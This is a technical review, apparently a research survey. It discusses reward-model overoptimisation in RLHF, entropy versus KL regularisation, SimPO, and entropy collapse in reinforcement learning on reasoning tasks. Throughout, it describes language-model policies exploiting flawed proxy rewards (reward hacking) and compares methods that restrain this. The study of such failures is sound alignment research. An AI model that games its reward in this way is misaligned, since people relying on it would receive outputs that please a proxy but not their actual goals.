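The stand-in, or "gold", model had 6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They fitted proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters to 90,000 of these labels. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded the language model's gold score, which the optimisation never used. They optimised either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

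The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. The curves peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. They fall back to the starting quality at about four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n and seven times for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, a divergence of 5.9 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats.

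Larger proxies and more comparisons led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a proxy of any size was barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones did not. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

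Suppose a proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with equal variance. On average, half of any gain in the proxy score is then real, so true quality rises more slowly than the proxy score but never declines. Because true quality did fall in the experiments, Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has a different distribution or the proxy fails in some other way, for instance because its errors depend on the kind of response.

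Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, the gold score at any given divergence did not improve. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would. Lambert, by contrast, states that a higher KL penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues tested the penalty with only one size of policy and one size of proxy, and they warn that their result may be sensitive to other settings. Their algorithm, PPO, also limits each update, which slows divergence even without a penalty.

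### How far a given amount of data allows a policy to move

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a model in which the true quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy that stays within K nats of the reference and learns from M comparisons can gain at most

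σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where p is the chance that a response in the data is relevant to a given prompt. The bound stops growing with K once K exceeds roughly log(pM), so moving further from the reference then brings only risk. Doubling the number of comparisons extends the useful distance by just 0.7 nats.

They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score, log M explained 99.0 per cent, and the square root of M explained only 80.3 per cent. The data therefore support very slow growth more firmly than the exact formula. The pattern persisted when random noise changed a third of the labels.

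Aouad and colleagues optimised by best-of-n sampling and by reweighting sampled responses in proportion to exp(r/β), which approximates the KL-regularised optimum. They trained no policies, so all their candidate responses came from the reference model. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so the rule may not carry over to it unchanged.

Developers can also keep collecting feedback as the policy changes. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining the reward model slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

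### Entropy in place of the KL penalty

Neither Gao and colleagues nor Aouad and colleagues varied the weight on entropy. Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with an entropy term of weight 1, because a policy trained this way should match the preferences in the reward model. They fitted reward models to a public dataset of 112,000 human comparisons, then trained OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B with PPO.

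They judged the text by its perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the tokens. At a perplexity of 7, the model typically gives the tokens it writes a probability of one in seven. OPT reached a perplexity of 2,344 with entropy regularisation, compared with about 7 with a KL penalty. The text it wrote with entropy regularisation no longer read as natural language, as the counting argument predicts. A perplexity of 2,344 is about 7.8 nats per token, not far below the 10.8 nats of completely random tokens.

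Llama degraded much less, with a perplexity of 7.15 under entropy and 5.48 under the KL penalty. Its vocabulary of 32,000 tokens is still large enough, by the counting argument, for the optimal policy to degrade badly, so the run probably stopped well short of the optimum. The temperature may also have been lower, because Xiao and colleagues report the same KL figure of 5.48 for a run in which they multiplied the reward by ten. If the entropy run used that scale too, its effective temperature was 0.1.

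### Restricting entropy to natural text

Xiao and colleagues' fix keeps the entropy term only where the reference probability is above a threshold, and applies a KL penalty below it. They measured the result with a matching divergence. The trained model generates two responses to each test prompt, and the score is the KL divergence between the distribution given by its relative probabilities for the two responses and the one given by the reward model's preference between them, with zero meaning perfect agreement.

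The table shows the settings used for the main reported gains of 29 and 41 per cent. The same weight applies to the entropy term and the KL penalty.

| Model and weight | Training | Matching divergence | Tokens per response | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 1.0 | KL penalty | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, 1.0 | Restricted entropy | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 |
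| OPT-1.3B, 0.1 | KL penalty | 1.16 | 110 | 6.81 | 1.85 |
| OPT-1.3B, 0.1 | Restricted entropy | 0.68 | 229 | 7.08 | 1.71 |

The text is readable again, and matching improved at every weight tested, though by varying amounts. At a weight of 0.1, the best Llama run lowered the divergence by only 13 per cent.

Entropy fell in both models, which is odd for a method built on an entropy term. The thresholds, which range from 0.1 to 0.5, may explain the fall. The code presumably applies them to single tokens, because almost no complete response would qualify. A response of 100 tokens reaches a probability of 0.1 only if its tokens average 98 per cent each. If the reference gives one token a probability of 60 per cent and all tokens have equal rewards, a threshold of 0.5 gives that token a weight of 1 and leaves the others with their combined weight of 0.4. The likely token's probability then rises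 to 71 per cent, so the restricted term lowers the policy's entropy.

The same interpretation explains the longer responses. A policy that copies the reference incurs no KL penalty, whatever the response length. Under the restricted term, it also receives a bonus of −log π_ref for each token above the threshold, so the total grows with the number of such tokens. The bonus is about 0.5 units for a token with a probability of 60 per cent. The responses grew to around 256 tokens, apparently the limit on generation.

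The extra length makes the gain in matching harder to interpret. Differences in length push the model's relative probabilities towards 0 and 1. If nearly all responses run to the length limit, that source of mismatch disappears without any change in the opinions the responses express. Xiao and colleagues compare the policy only with the reward model, so their measurements support the claim that restricted entropy brings a policy closer to its reward model, but do not show whether people prefer the results.

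### SimPO as a maximum-entropy method

In a study published in September 2025 and later revised, Çağatan and Akgün begin by deriving Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), a method that already worked, from the maximum-entropy objective. SimPO, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2024, is an alternative to DPO that trains a language model on recorded comparisons. Unlike DPO, it needs no reference policy, and it also needs no separate reward model.

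The derivation reverses the softmax, which gives the reward as r = α log π + α log Z. Inserting this into the Bradley–Terry model for a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ gives

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( α log π(y⁺) − α log π(y⁻) ).

The term α log Z is the same for both responses and cancels. Çağatan and Akgün then replace α with c/|y|, where c is a constant and |y| is the number of tokens in the response, and subtract a margin γ. The loss for one comparison becomes

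−log σ( (c/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺) − (c/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻) − γ ),

which is SimPO. In effect, the reward of a response is c times its average log-probability per token.

One step needs care, because α log Z no longer cancels if α differs between the two responses. Starting again from an objective whose temperature is c/|y| for each response gives the condition

r(y) = (c/|y|)( log π(y) + 1 ) − λ,

where λ is the same for all responses to a prompt. The difference between two rewards then contains SimPO's expression plus c(1/|y⁺| − 1/|y⁻|). For c = 1 and responses of 25 and 50 tokens, this extra term is 0.02 in size. SimPO is therefore an exact solution for responses of equal length and a close approximation otherwise. The margin does not come from the entropy objective at all. Çağatan and Akgün borrow it from other work to push the two responses further apart.

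### Training with entropy online

If SimPO is maximum-entropy training on recorded data, the same objective might also work online, where the policy generates new responses and a reward model scores them. Çağatan and Akgün tested this on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with short summaries. They used language models from the Pythia suite with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The training algorithm, RLOO, samples several summaries for each post and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. With entropy, a summary's reward was

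r(x, y) − (c/|y|) log π(y|x),

and for comparison they trained with an ordinary KL penalty of β = 0.05.

The study tested six values of the entropy coefficient c: 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Including the control experiments and two learning rates for each model, it covers more than 40 training runs, each about one pass through the data. GPT-4o-mini judged the results by choosing between the trained model's summary and the one in the dataset.

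| Model | Learning rate | Result with entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 10⁻⁶ | Every run overoptimised |
| 1B | 10⁻⁷ | Stable, with reasonably good win rates |
| 2.8B | 10⁻⁷ | No run beat the supervised model |
| 2.8B | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | No run beat the supervised model |

With a KL penalty, training worked at 10⁻⁶ for both models. Good KL runs won about 50 to 55 per cent of comparisons, against 30 to 35 per cent for the supervised model. The paper shows only reward, entropy and KL divergence curves for the 6.9B runs, so the conclusions about quality are based on the two smaller models.

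The improvement in the stable 1B runs came from the lower learning rate, not from entropy regularisation, since the run with the entropy coefficient set to zero also had a win rate of about 50 per cent. A lower learning rate keeps the policy closer to its starting point for the same number of steps, which has much the same effect as stopping early.

During evaluation, each model always chose its most likely next token. If entropy regularisation had only flattened the probabilities without changing their order, the summaries would still have been good. In the failed 2.8B runs, training must therefore have changed which tokens the model ranked first, rather than only adding randomness.

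### Rising entropy in the runs that failed

Çağatan and Akgün observed that the entropy term declined and then levelled off in successful runs, but rose in runs that overoptimised. They conclude that entropy makes reward hacking worse. The theory of reward error gives a reason to expect this, because the entropy term rewards drift into bad text. But the pattern is a correlation. A policy that drifts into unfamiliar text for any other reason may also become less certain about its next token, so the rise in entropy could be a result of the drift.

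The KL divergence from the supervised model grew almost linearly in the entropy runs, whereas with a well-tuned KL penalty its growth soon became very slow. The 1B and 2.8B entropy runs ended at nearly the same divergence, yet only the larger model collapsed. Size alone probably does not explain the difference. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) summarises earlier results showing that policy size had little effect on overoptimisation by reinforcement learning, and that a 6.9B model overoptimised less than a 1B model under methods such as DPO. The same divergence can also be harmless with one reward model and harmful with another.

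Another possibility is that the algorithm's steps were too large. In the entropy runs, the divergence between one version of the policy and the next kept growing, even in runs that ended well. In the KL runs it stayed stable, even with a penalty so weak that the policy overoptimised. PPO-style training limits such steps by clipping, which stops a token from contributing to the update once its probability has changed by more than a factor of 1 ± ε in the favoured direction.

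Çağatan and Akgün reduced the clipping parameter ε from 0.2 to 0.0001 for the 2.8B model at the lowest learning rate, and the runs still overoptimised. This is evidence against large individual updates being the main cause of overoptimisation. It does not rule out slow drift, because clipping is relative to a recent version of the policy, so the policy can still move far from the supervised model in many small steps.

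### Reversing the sign

The sign-flip test goes beyond correlation, because it changes the entropy term and keeps the other settings. Çağatan and Akgün rewarded low entropy instead of high entropy:

r(x, y) + (c/|y|) log π(y|x).

Every run with the usual sign had failed on the 1B model at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but training was now stable at c = 0.05 and c = 0.1. At c = 0.05, the win rate was competitive with that of KL training. A coefficient of 0.01 was too weak to restrain the policy, and coefficients of 0.2 and above stopped it from improving.

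The reversed term resembles the half of a KL penalty that penalises text with low probability under the reference. At the start of training, the policy and the reference are the same, so log π equals log π_ref and both terms penalise the same text. But the reversed term uses the policy's own probabilities, which change during training. Once the policy assigns high probability to bad text, the reversed term no longer penalises it.

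This may be why the reversal did not help the 2.8B model, where no coefficient gave a stable improvement at either learning rate. Small coefficients stalled training and larger ones led to overoptimisation, the reverse of what happened at 1B. This is surprising because a stronger penalty should restrain a policy more. Each setting used a single random seed, so chance may account for part of this.

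### Unequal weights on entropy and KL divergence

The coefficients on entropy and the KL penalty can't be compared directly, because Çağatan and Akgün divided the entropy term by the length of the summary but not the KL penalty. For a summary of 50 tokens, close to the limit of 53, the weights per nat are as follows.

| Training | Coefficient | Reward per nat of entropy | Charge per nat of improbability under the reference |
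|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, smallest | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Entropy, largest | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 |
| KL penalty | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A KL penalty contains an entropy bonus, and the successful KL runs gave entropy five times as much weight as the strongest entropy run did. A higher weight on entropy therefore can't by itself explain why the entropy runs failed. The KL runs differed in the last column, the penalty on text to which the reference model assigns low probability.

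The results at the smallest coefficient, c = 0.01, support the same reading. A policy that chose tokens at random would gain about 0.11 units of reward from the entropy bonus, and one with an entropy of 1 nat per token would gain only 0.01, while the normalised rewards had a standard deviation of about 1. Training with this coefficient is therefore almost the same as training without regularisation, yet it also failed at 2.8B. The results clearly show that entropy at these weights does not prevent overoptimisation. The evidence that entropy causes it is weaker and comes mainly from the 1B sign-flip test.

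Each setting was run with only one seed, which weakens the finer comparisons more than the 2.8B result. All twelve combinations of coefficient and learning rate failed at that size, which is unlikely to be chance. But all twelve runs used the same dataset, training recipe and judge. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, may favour certain lengths and styles, and the study has no human ratings to check it against. The Pythia models were also small and dated by 2025, and the summaries were short. A stronger reward model might stay reliable under more drift, while longer responses give entropy more tokens over which to accumulate.

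Xiao and colleagues summed entropy over the whole response, with weights that were probably 0.1 or 1, and OPT's text became gibberish. The largest weight Çağatan and Akgün used was equivalent to about 0.01 on that scale. Neither group tested the weights in between for a summary of this length, though the counting argument gives little reason to expect good results there.

### Why SimPO may work offline

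SimPO corresponds to the same objective and performs well on recorded comparisons. Çağatan and Akgün cite the data as one protection, because a model trained offline learns from responses that someone has already written and compared, and never searches for new text that a reward model overrates.

Another reason the counting problem does not arise in SimPO is that the pretrained model in effect supplies an implicit reward that already rates meaningless strings very low. In online training, the reward model scores nonsense by extrapolation and may score it highly. In SimPO, the reward of any text is c times its average log-probability per token. A pretrained model might give fluent text an average of −1.5 nats per token and random tokens an average of −10, so with c = 1 the reward for nonsense starts 8.5 units lower, and no comparison in the data encourages the model to close this gap.

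The margin γ may partly replace the reference policy. The DPO loss contains the term β log( π_ref(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁻) ), which shifts the required gap between the two responses by an amount specific to each pair. Çağatan and Akgün tracked this ratio while training the 1B model with DPO and found that its average stayed within a fairly narrow range, so a fixed number could approximate it. But the margin can't be essential, because the original SimPO paper reports that SimPO with γ = 0 performs comparably to DPO.

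These protections failed when Çağatan and Akgün trained the 1B model with SimPO at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which suits DPO. Every version overoptimised, and larger margins made the problem worse. SimPO worked well at 2 × 10⁻⁷. In the failed runs, the log-probabilities of the recorded responses fell to extreme lows. This can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between the two responses. A model can reduce the loss by making both less likely, provided the rejected one falls faster. The lost probability then goes to responses that nobody has compared.

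DPO is also vulnerable to overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline in win rate and may have worsened it. Huang and colleagues had reported that a chi-squared term lets such methods train for several passes through the data, where DPO collapses after one, but Çağatan and Akgün could not reproduce this. Offline training thus delays overoptimisation but does not guarantee against it, even with a reference policy in the loss.

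### Other restraints and combinations with a KL penalty

Çağatan and Akgün suspect that methods without a reference policy are fragile in general. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) provides a counterexample. Its method penalises large gradients, which steers training towards regions where small changes to the policy have little effect on the objective. The experiments used models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and the strength of each method was tuned separately. Training without regularisation usually improved only modestly on the supervised model. A KL penalty raised the largest model's score from 26.3 to 52.8 per cent, but the smallest model's score rose only from 12.8 to 16.9 per cent.

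Gradient regularisation without any KL penalty generally did better still, especially with weaker reward models. With the strongest reward model, a KL penalty with a periodically reset reference did slightly better. Training can therefore avoid some reward hacking without a fixed reference policy, and the problem with entropy regularisation is what it rewards. The result also fits Çağatan and Akgün's guess that unrestrained reward maximisation produces sharper gradients and therefore more aggressive updates.

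Entropy might still be useful alongside a KL penalty, which would supply the missing pull towards sensible text. The restricted method of Xiao and colleagues comes close to this, but it applies the entropy term to some tokens and the KL penalty to others. Wang and colleagues use both terms on the same responses, though without training a policy. Their objective can be rearranged as

E( s r(x, y) ) − w D(π ‖ π_ref) + (1 − w) H(π),

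where s scales the reward and w divides the regularisation between the two terms. To approximate the optimum, they draw a set of candidate responses from the reference model and select one with probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x)^(w − 1) exp( s r(x, y) ).

When two responses have equal rewards and the reference produces one 100 times as often as the other, the ratio remains 100 to 1 at w = 1, where the KL penalty acts alone. At w = 0.5, the selection rule favours the rarer response by a factor of 10 whenever both are candidates, so with enough candidates the ratio in the final output falls to 10 to 1.

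Wang and colleagues report that calibrating the weights made the output more robust to a wrong reward while preserving performance on visual questions and mathematics. Because the calibration adjusts all the weights together, the result does not show how much entropy contributed.

Selecting from a fixed set of candidates also avoids the main danger of the entropy term, which is that it can promote meaningless text. A meaningless string that the reference produces once in a billion draws will almost never appear among a few hundred candidates. During training, the policy generates its own candidates, and text that the reference would hardly ever write can become common as the policy is updated.

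## Records of policy entropy in training runs for reasoning

Most published records of policy entropy come from language models learning mathematics, programming or tool use through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In these runs, a program checks each response, usually by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running tests, and awards 1 for success and 0 for failure. Because this reward is nearly right, problems in these runs usually come from the training algorithm. When a run with a learned reward fails, the cause may be the algorithm or the reward, and comparing the run with these records helps to identify which.

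### Entropy traded for score

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 open models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters with no entropy bonus and no KL penalty. Across 2,400 steps of training, 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in test score came in the first 200 steps. The first 800 steps, a third of training, accounted for more than 93 per cent of both.

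For each model, two fitted constants were enough to relate the score R to the average entropy per token H:

R = b − a exp(H).

A fall in entropy from 0.5 to 0.1 nats raises the score by 0.54a, and the remaining fall to zero adds only 0.11a. The score therefore has a ceiling of b − a, which the policy reaches at zero entropy. For one family of models, Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 36 training steps and predicted the next 200 with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Three training algorithms produced the same curve on the same model, so a and b seem to depend on the model and the data.

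The forecasts are better evidence than the fit, because a formula with two fitted constants can relate almost any two curves that level off together. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives an approximate form of the relation but assumes a target policy with a perfect average score and a learning rate that shrinks exponentially. *No Free Lunch* (2025) also reports scores that rise as entropy falls. These results don't show that entropy limits the score, because a model that learns the right answers becomes both more accurate and more certain. Cui and colleagues add that experiments with other models, or with data from other policies, have found different patterns.

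### Why an update lowers entropy

The network gives each possible token a raw score z(a), its logit, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If an update changes the logits by Δz, each probability changes by π(a) times the gap between Δz(a) and its average. Substituting this into the definition of entropy gives, for small updates,

ΔH ≈ −Cov( log π(a), Δz(a) ),

with the covariance taken over tokens drawn from the policy. Entropy falls when an update raises tokens that were already likely.

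Let A(a) be the advantage of a token, meaning the reward that follows it minus the policy's average reward, and let η be the step size. If every token had its own independent logit, a plain policy-gradient update would change that logit by ηπ(a)A(a), so

ΔH ≈ −η Cov( log π(a), π(a)A(a) ).

Suppose a policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent, and only one earns a reward of 1. If the likely token is right, entropy falls by 0.071η. If the rare token is right, entropy at first rises by the same amount. It keeps rising until the two tokens are equally likely, then falls as the right one becomes more likely. With a correct reward and a single right answer, entropy must eventually fall, so a fall alone doesn't indicate a fault.

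Pretrained models tend to be right when they are confident, so entropy starts to fall early in training. In a run on a 7-billion-parameter model, Cui and colleagues found that the covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage stayed positive throughout and was larger on easy prompts than on hard ones. A few tokens account for much of this covariance. At the first step, the top 0.02 per cent of tokens averaged 5.65, against 0.003 for all tokens.

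Papers from 2026 revise the formula. All the versions for independent logits have the form

ΔH ≈ −η E( w(a) A(a) (log π(a) + H) ),

and differ in the weight w.

| Version | Weight w | Weight at π = 0.99 | Weight at π = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, policy gradient | π | 0.99 | 0.2 |
| Cui and colleagues, natural gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Xu and colleagues | (1 − π)² | 0.0001 | 0.64 |

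The last row comes from *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The versions differ sharply in how much a nearly certain token matters, but in all of them, rewarding a token lowers entropy if its probability is above exp(−H) and raises entropy if it is below.

Petrenko and colleagues drop the assumption that logits are independent. In a real network all tokens share the same weights, so an update for one token also affects others. Their general formula multiplies the advantage of one token by the log-probability of another and by the overlap between the two tokens' gradients. If the gradients of different tokens do not overlap, the formula reduces to the first row of the table.

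Two tests of the theory appear to disagree, probably because they tested different formulas. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, compared predicted and observed changes over 44 intervals between saved checkpoints. The prediction had the right direction in 42 and explained 94 per cent of the variation. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* found only weak correlations. Yu and colleagues used changes in the logits, which makes the prediction close to a mathematical identity. The other paper used advantages, which requires assuming that training follows plain gradient descent, and it suggests that the optimiser used in practice may break this assumption. The covariance therefore explains the makeup of a fall in entropy, but predicts the effect of a given reward less reliably.

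### Entropy bonuses and KL penalties

Cui and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, an entropy bonus, with four fixed coefficients. The bonus had little effect at 0.0001 and 0.001, and entropy exploded at 0.01. At 0.005 entropy was stable, but the model did no better than the alternatives.

Mistral, a French AI company, reported in *Magistral* (2025) that with the same entropy coefficient, entropy fell in training on mathematics alone but rose too far on a mixture of mathematics and programming. Mistral relied on looser clipping instead of an entropy bonus. Adaptive coefficients partly solve this problem, but they still need a target entropy.

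A KL penalty also held entropy steady in Cui and colleagues' runs, but it lowered the scores. When the reward is accurate, a fixed reference policy mostly holds the model back from solutions it should adopt. One way to avoid this is to reset the reference policy periodically. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a recipe called ProRL combines such resets with a KL penalty and looser clipping, which has allowed training to continue for thousands of steps.

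### Clipping

PPO and GRPO usually make several updates on each batch of responses, and clipping commonly stops a token from contributing to them once its probability has changed by 20 per cent. Because this limit is proportional, tokens that are already likely can gain more probability. A token at 60 per cent can rise to 72 per cent in a batch, while one at 1 per cent can rise only to 1.2 per cent.

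*DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system, raised the upper limit to 28 per cent and left the lower one at 20 per cent. A token with a starting probability of 1 per cent that rises by the maximum in every batch then reaches 50 per cent in 16 batches instead of 22. In support of the reasoning behind this change, Xu and colleagues found that most tokens stopped at the upper limit would have raised entropy, while most stopped at the lower limit would have reduced it. *DLER* (2025) reports that many of the tokens at the upper limit are transitional words that start a new step of reasoning.

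Clipping changes entropy even when the reward carries no information. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, study rewards decided by a coin toss. These rewards are unrelated to a token's probability, so the covariance formula predicts no change in entropy. Chen and colleagues still observe a fall, which they attribute to clipping, a factor the formula leaves out. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves, also for random rewards, that the two clipping limits have opposite effects on entropy.

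Developers can therefore adjust entropy by changing the limits, but only coarsely. In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), a lower limit of 10 per cent made entropy rise throughout training, while limits of 20 per cent or more drove it towards zero. Both outcomes hurt mathematics scores.

Petrenko and colleagues prove that if every token stays within DAPO's clipping limits, entropy after a batch is between 0.8 and 1.28 times its value before it. Entropy could still collapse quickly, because ten batches at the lower bound would leave 11 per cent of the original. The theorem is somewhat idealised, since clipping only stops further updates from a sampled token and can't keep every other token within the limits.

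Loosening the upper clipping limit has had mixed results. In *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025), it prevented entropy collapse in an 8-billion-parameter model, but progress later stalled. Early in that run, the uncertain tokens included words such as "wait" and "perhaps". Later they were mostly stock connectives such as "so", although entropy was high. In *Anti-Length Shift* (2026), which trains models to give shorter answers, entropy kept falling despite the looser limit.

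### Acting on a few tokens

Since a small share of tokens produces most of the covariance, Cui and colleagues tried restraining only those. For each token in a batch, they subtract the batch averages from its log-probability and its advantage, then multiply the two differences. Clip-Cov randomly picks 2 in every 10,000 of the batch's tokens, from those whose product is far above average, and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov selects the tokens with the highest products and penalises changes in their probabilities from the policy that generated the batch.

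| Method | Average score, 7B model | Average score, 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO, looser upper clipping | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

When the entropy of ordinary GRPO had levelled off, KL-Cov's was more than ten times as high. The gains did not fully carry over to the smaller models that Yu and colleagues trained, where KL-Cov beat GRPO by 4 points at 7 billion parameters but trailed it by 1 point at 3 billion. In their larger Clip-Cov run, accuracy on one test fell from 60.8 per cent at step 3,600 to 0.2 per cent at step 4,000, as responses grew to the length limit and stopped giving a final answer in the required form. Nearly every response failed and so received the same reward, which left Clip-Cov with almost nothing to act on.

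Xu and colleagues' method involves every token. It estimates the total increase U and total decrease D in entropy that a batch would cause, and computes

λ = (D − U) / (D + U).

It then multiplies the entropy-raising updates by 1 + λ and the others by 1 − λ. If D = 3 and U = 1, λ is 0.5 and both totals become 1.5. The estimated net change is zero, so entropy stays roughly constant. Xu and colleagues report better scores than the alternatives on two models. But the rule cannot separate a harmful loss of entropy from the certainty that comes with learning, so it counteracts both.

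*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) is a practitioner's log that covers several of these remedies in sequence. Verma trained a small model to answer questions using a search tool.

| Version | Remedy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps |
| 2 and 3 | Entropy bonus | Collapsed or exploded, depending on the coefficient |
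| 4 | Looser upper clipping | Collapsed later |
| 5 | Clip-Cov and looser upper clipping | About 0.73, drifting towards 0.64 by step 750 |

In the first version, the average choice went from roughly 95/5 to 99/1. Sampled responses then became so alike that they earned nearly equal rewards, which left little to learn from. Verma concludes that no fixed bonus can work, because the pressure on entropy varies during training. This conclusion is too strong, since Cui and colleagues' run with a fixed bonus of 0.005 was stable, although the stability brought no gain.

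The log shows how runs fail, but it is weak as a comparison of remedies. The entropy figures for versions 1 and 5 are so far apart that other differences between the runs probably contributed to the gap. Verma also chose checkpoints using only about 36 questions per dataset, and version 5's best scores fell from 66.7 and 41.7 per cent to 55.6 and 35.0 per cent on 500 questions.

### Rounding errors and repeated updates

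Rounding error causes some entropy collapse. To save memory, training software commonly stores numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. PPO and its relatives compute the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one by subtracting their logarithms and exponentiating the result. Petrenko and colleagues prove that rounding the logarithms before subtracting them makes this ratio too high on average. The ratio then reaches its upper limit too early for rewarded tokens and its lower limit too late for penalised ones. Both effects reduce entropy, which is the opposite of what DAPO's limits are meant to do.

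The remedy was to keep the logarithms at full precision and train in float16, a 16-bit format with finer steps. With these changes, entropy under DAPO rose instead of collapsing when an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on AppWorld, a set of tasks for tool-using agents. Petrenko and colleagues suggest that some collapses in earlier papers may have been artefacts of numerical precision.

The average bias looks too small to be the whole explanation. For tokens with probabilities between about 0.03 and 2 per cent, bfloat16 stores the logarithm in steps of 0.031. If rounding errors are spread evenly, the ratio is too high by only about 0.01 per cent on average, although a single ratio can be wrong by 3 per cent. Float16 also reduced the mismatch between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them. The experiment changed the bias and the mismatch together, so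 it does not show which mattered more.

The effect of making several updates per batch is less settled. In Petrenko and colleagues' experiments, GRPO lost nearly 90 per cent of its entropy, while an algorithm that made one update per batch lost considerably less. Xu and colleagues compared GRPO with eight updates and with one, and in both versions entropy fell from about 0.25 nats to nearly zero, mostly in the first 50 steps. Xu and colleagues list a learning rate 2.8 times higher for single-update methods, which may have cancelled the benefit. Their model was also already specialised in mathematics, and Petrenko and colleagues expect single-update training to lose entropy too when the starting model is well matched to the task.

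### Sampling temperature during training

A higher sampling temperature T makes the training responses more varied without adding anything to the objective. Nvidia's *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) recommends setting T so that the entropy of the flattened distribution stays near 0.3 nats, about the entropy of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 91% and 9%. This keeps the samples varied, but it doesn't stop the underlying policy from sharpening. A policy that gives the first token 99% needs T = 2 to sample it 91% of the time, and one that gives it 99.9% needs T = 3. At these temperatures, the many meaningless tokens in the vocabulary also become more likely.

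Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, compare changing the samples with changing the objective in training without a verifier, where a response earns a reward for agreeing with the majority of the model's own answers. Such training drives the policy towards a single answer. They find that the sampling temperature affects how fast this happens but not whether it does, while a strong enough exploration term in the reward or the loss changes the policy that training ends with.

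In the simplest version of their model, the reward for an answer is the probability that another sample agrees with it, and a term with coefficient c pulls the policy towards a uniform choice among n answers. With ten answers, training always ends near a single answer if c is below 0.1, and always ends at the uniform policy if c is above 0.28. In between, the outcome depends on the start. If one answer leads with probability M below one half and the others are equally likely, preventing collapse requires

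c > (n/(n − 1)) M(1 − M).

When the leader is at 30 per cent, the coefficient needed to prevent collapse is 0.23. Once the leader has passed 50 per cent, the coefficient must be above 0.28, so a smaller one is enough to maintain exploration at the start.

The coefficient a bonus needs also depends on its form and on where the algorithm adds it. For a bonus on rare answers added to the reward before GRPO's normalisation, the threshold coefficient is 1/log(G − 1) for groups of G responses, or 0.37 when G is 16. A bonus added after normalisation needs a coefficient two to three times as large. In a test on mathematics problems, a bonus added before normalisation prevented collapse and kept more correct answers among the samples, but single-attempt accuracy fell.

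The thresholds depend on the reward. When answers earn reward for matching the majority, the two limits on c for ten answers are 0.36 and 0.77 with groups of 16, and none of these numbers should be expected to hold for verified rewards. The distinction between how fast the policy changes and where it ends up applies more generally. Without an entropy or KL term, the best policy for a fixed reward is deterministic whenever one response scores highest, and sampling more widely during training does not change that.

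### Does low entropy hurt performance?

Cui and colleagues' formula describes runs without interventions on entropy. KL-Cov had far more entropy than plain GRPO and scored higher, whereas it would have scored lower if the formula were causal. A bonus that stabilised entropy brought no improvement. Cui and colleagues report seeing no relationship between performance and the level of entropy that their interventions produce.

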